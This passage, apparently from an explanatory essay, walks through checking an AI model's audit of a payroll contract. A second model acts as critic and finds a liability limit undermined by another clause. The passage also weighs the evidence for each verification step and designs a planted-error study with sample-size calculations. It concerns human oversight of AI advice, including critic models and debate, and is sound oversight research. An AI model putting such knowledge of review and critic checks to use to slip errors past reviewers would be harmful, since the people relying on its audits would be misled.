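Every quotation is accurate. For term 22, the policy requires the supplier to accept liability of at least £1 million for lost data, and clause 14 sets the limit at £2 million. Her doubt seems to have been unfounded.

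She uses a model from another developer as the critic. Edmond and colleagues note that agreement between two analysts means little if the second already knew the first one's conclusion, so she has the critic assess the contract and the policy before showing it the audit. She then asks it to name the clause each objection is based on, because specific criticism helped weaker AI judges in the experiments on debate.

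The critic makes three objections. Two turn out to be wrong when the manager reads the clauses. The third is that clause 31 limits the supplier's liability to one month's fees if a subcontractor loses the data. According to Schedule 2, which she originally left out, a subcontractor stores all the data. The £2 million limit in clause 14 will therefore never apply, and term 22 breaks the policy.

Her own check missed this because the audit had quoted clause 14 correctly and hadn't mentioned clause 31. Confronting the first model wouldn't change the decision, whether its reply was an apology or a claim that such limits are normal in the industry. She has found one serious error, a term that another clause undermines, so the lawyer reviews the nine cleared terms that other clauses could affect.

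The officer spends about 215 minutes on the procedure, including 30 on the prompts and 30 on the critic's objections. The lawyer needs 140 minutes to review the five flagged terms and the nine others, at ten minutes each. Reviewing all 40 terms would have taken the lawyer 400 minutes, so the company saves 260 minutes of the lawyer's time but only 45 minutes overall. These figures leave out the time spent on the screening test, which the company can spread over many contracts. For a contract with ten terms, it would make more sense to ask the lawyer straight away.

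### Which steps have direct evidence?

Researchers have tested some of these steps with people using AI advice. The case for the others comes from trials, mathematics or experiments on AI judges.

| Step | Main support | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Screen the system | Jurors respond to an examiner's poor test record | Analogy |
| Obtain prompts and sources | Horizon and Watson Grinding trials | Analogy |
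| Record a view first | Experiments on cognitive forcing | Direct, but people may also reject good advice |
| Fix what counts as failure | Interactive proofs with a set threshold | Theory |
| Ask for particulars | Experiments with sources and separated steps | Direct, on short questions and school maths |
| Verify elsewhere | People with a search engine were less misled than people given a model's explanations | Direct, but with older models |
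| Use a critic | Debates read by people, and critics advising AI judges | Partly direct |
| Decide by a set rule | Interactive proofs | Theory |

Screening needs less support from experiments than the table suggests. Running a system on terms with known answers measures its accuracy directly, so that measurement doesn't depend on how jurors judge fingerprint examiners. Only the assumption that reviewers will use the result sensibly rests on analogy.

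The eight steps have also not been tested together. Each could be reasonable and the procedure still poor if people get tired by the sixth step, or if passing the early steps makes them careless about the later ones.

### A test with planted errors

A fair test would measure whether the procedure increases sensitivity. Researchers could take several hundred contract terms that a panel of lawyers has confirmed are correct, leave half unchanged, and plant one error in each of the others, such as a wrong figure, an outdated rule or a missing exception.

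Each participant would have an hour to review 20 terms, ten sound and ten flawed, drawn at random from the pool. The researchers would randomly assign half the participants to question the model using steps three to eight. The other half would have the same audit, contract and policy, but couldn't question the model or use a critic. Both groups need equal time because otherwise the procedure might produce better results only because people spent longer on the task. The researchers shouldn't tell participants that half the terms are flawed, because that alone would make them suspicious.

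Planted errors can make the procedure look better than it is. If researchers edit a mistake into an audit and a participant asks about it, the model may correct it immediately because it would never have made that mistake itself. Researchers should therefore also include some errors that the model made and report those results separately.

They could also vary the audit's fluency by giving half the participants in each group polished explanations and the rest a plainer version with the same content. If polish makes people accept more flawed terms when they review without the procedure but not when they use it, the procedure protects people from a model more fluent than they are.

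Suppose the researchers hope for results like these:

| | Sound terms accepted | Flawed terms accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain review | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Challenge procedure | 85% | 40% | 45 points |

The gain in sensitivity is 45 − 30, or 15 points. The number of judgements needed for each of the four percentages is

*n* = 7.85 × (sum of *p*(1 − *p*)) ÷ gain²

where *p* is each acceptance rate in turn, and 7.85 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level. The sum is 0.09 + 0.24 + 0.1275 + 0.24, or 0.6975. With a gain of 0.15, *n* comes to 244, so the study needs 976 people if each judges one term.

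The test needs far fewer people if each judges 20, though not 20 times fewer, because some reviewers are better than others. The last column assumes that reviewers' true gaps vary with a standard deviation of 15 points. For simplicity, the calculation uses the same acceptance rates for the smaller gains.

| Gain to detect | People needed, one term each | People needed, 20 terms each |
|---|---|---|
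| 15 points | 976 | 82 |
| 10 points | 2,192 | 182 |
| 5 points | 8,760 | 722 |

A company could run the 82-person version with its own staff. A gain of five points might be worth having, but detecting it would take a large research project. A study that finds no effect with 82 people therefore can't rule out a small benefit.

### When a gain in sensitivity is worth the cost

Even a clear gain doesn't prove that people should use the procedure, because real advice is seldom wrong half the time. If 50 of 1,000 audited terms are flawed, then at the acceptance rates above, the procedure accepts ten fewer flawed terms than a plain review (20 instead of 30) but rejects about 48 more sound ones.

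The procedure is then worthwhile only if accepting a flawed term does nearly five times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, even ignoring any extra time the procedure takes. If half the terms were flawed, it would prevent 100 mistakes and reject only 25 more sound terms. The same procedure therefore becomes harder to justify as models become more accurate, except where a single mistake would be very harmful.

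In the payroll contract, for example, wrongly rejecting a sound term wastes ten minutes of a lawyer's time, while accepting term 22 could leave the company with almost no compensation if someone loses its staff's data.
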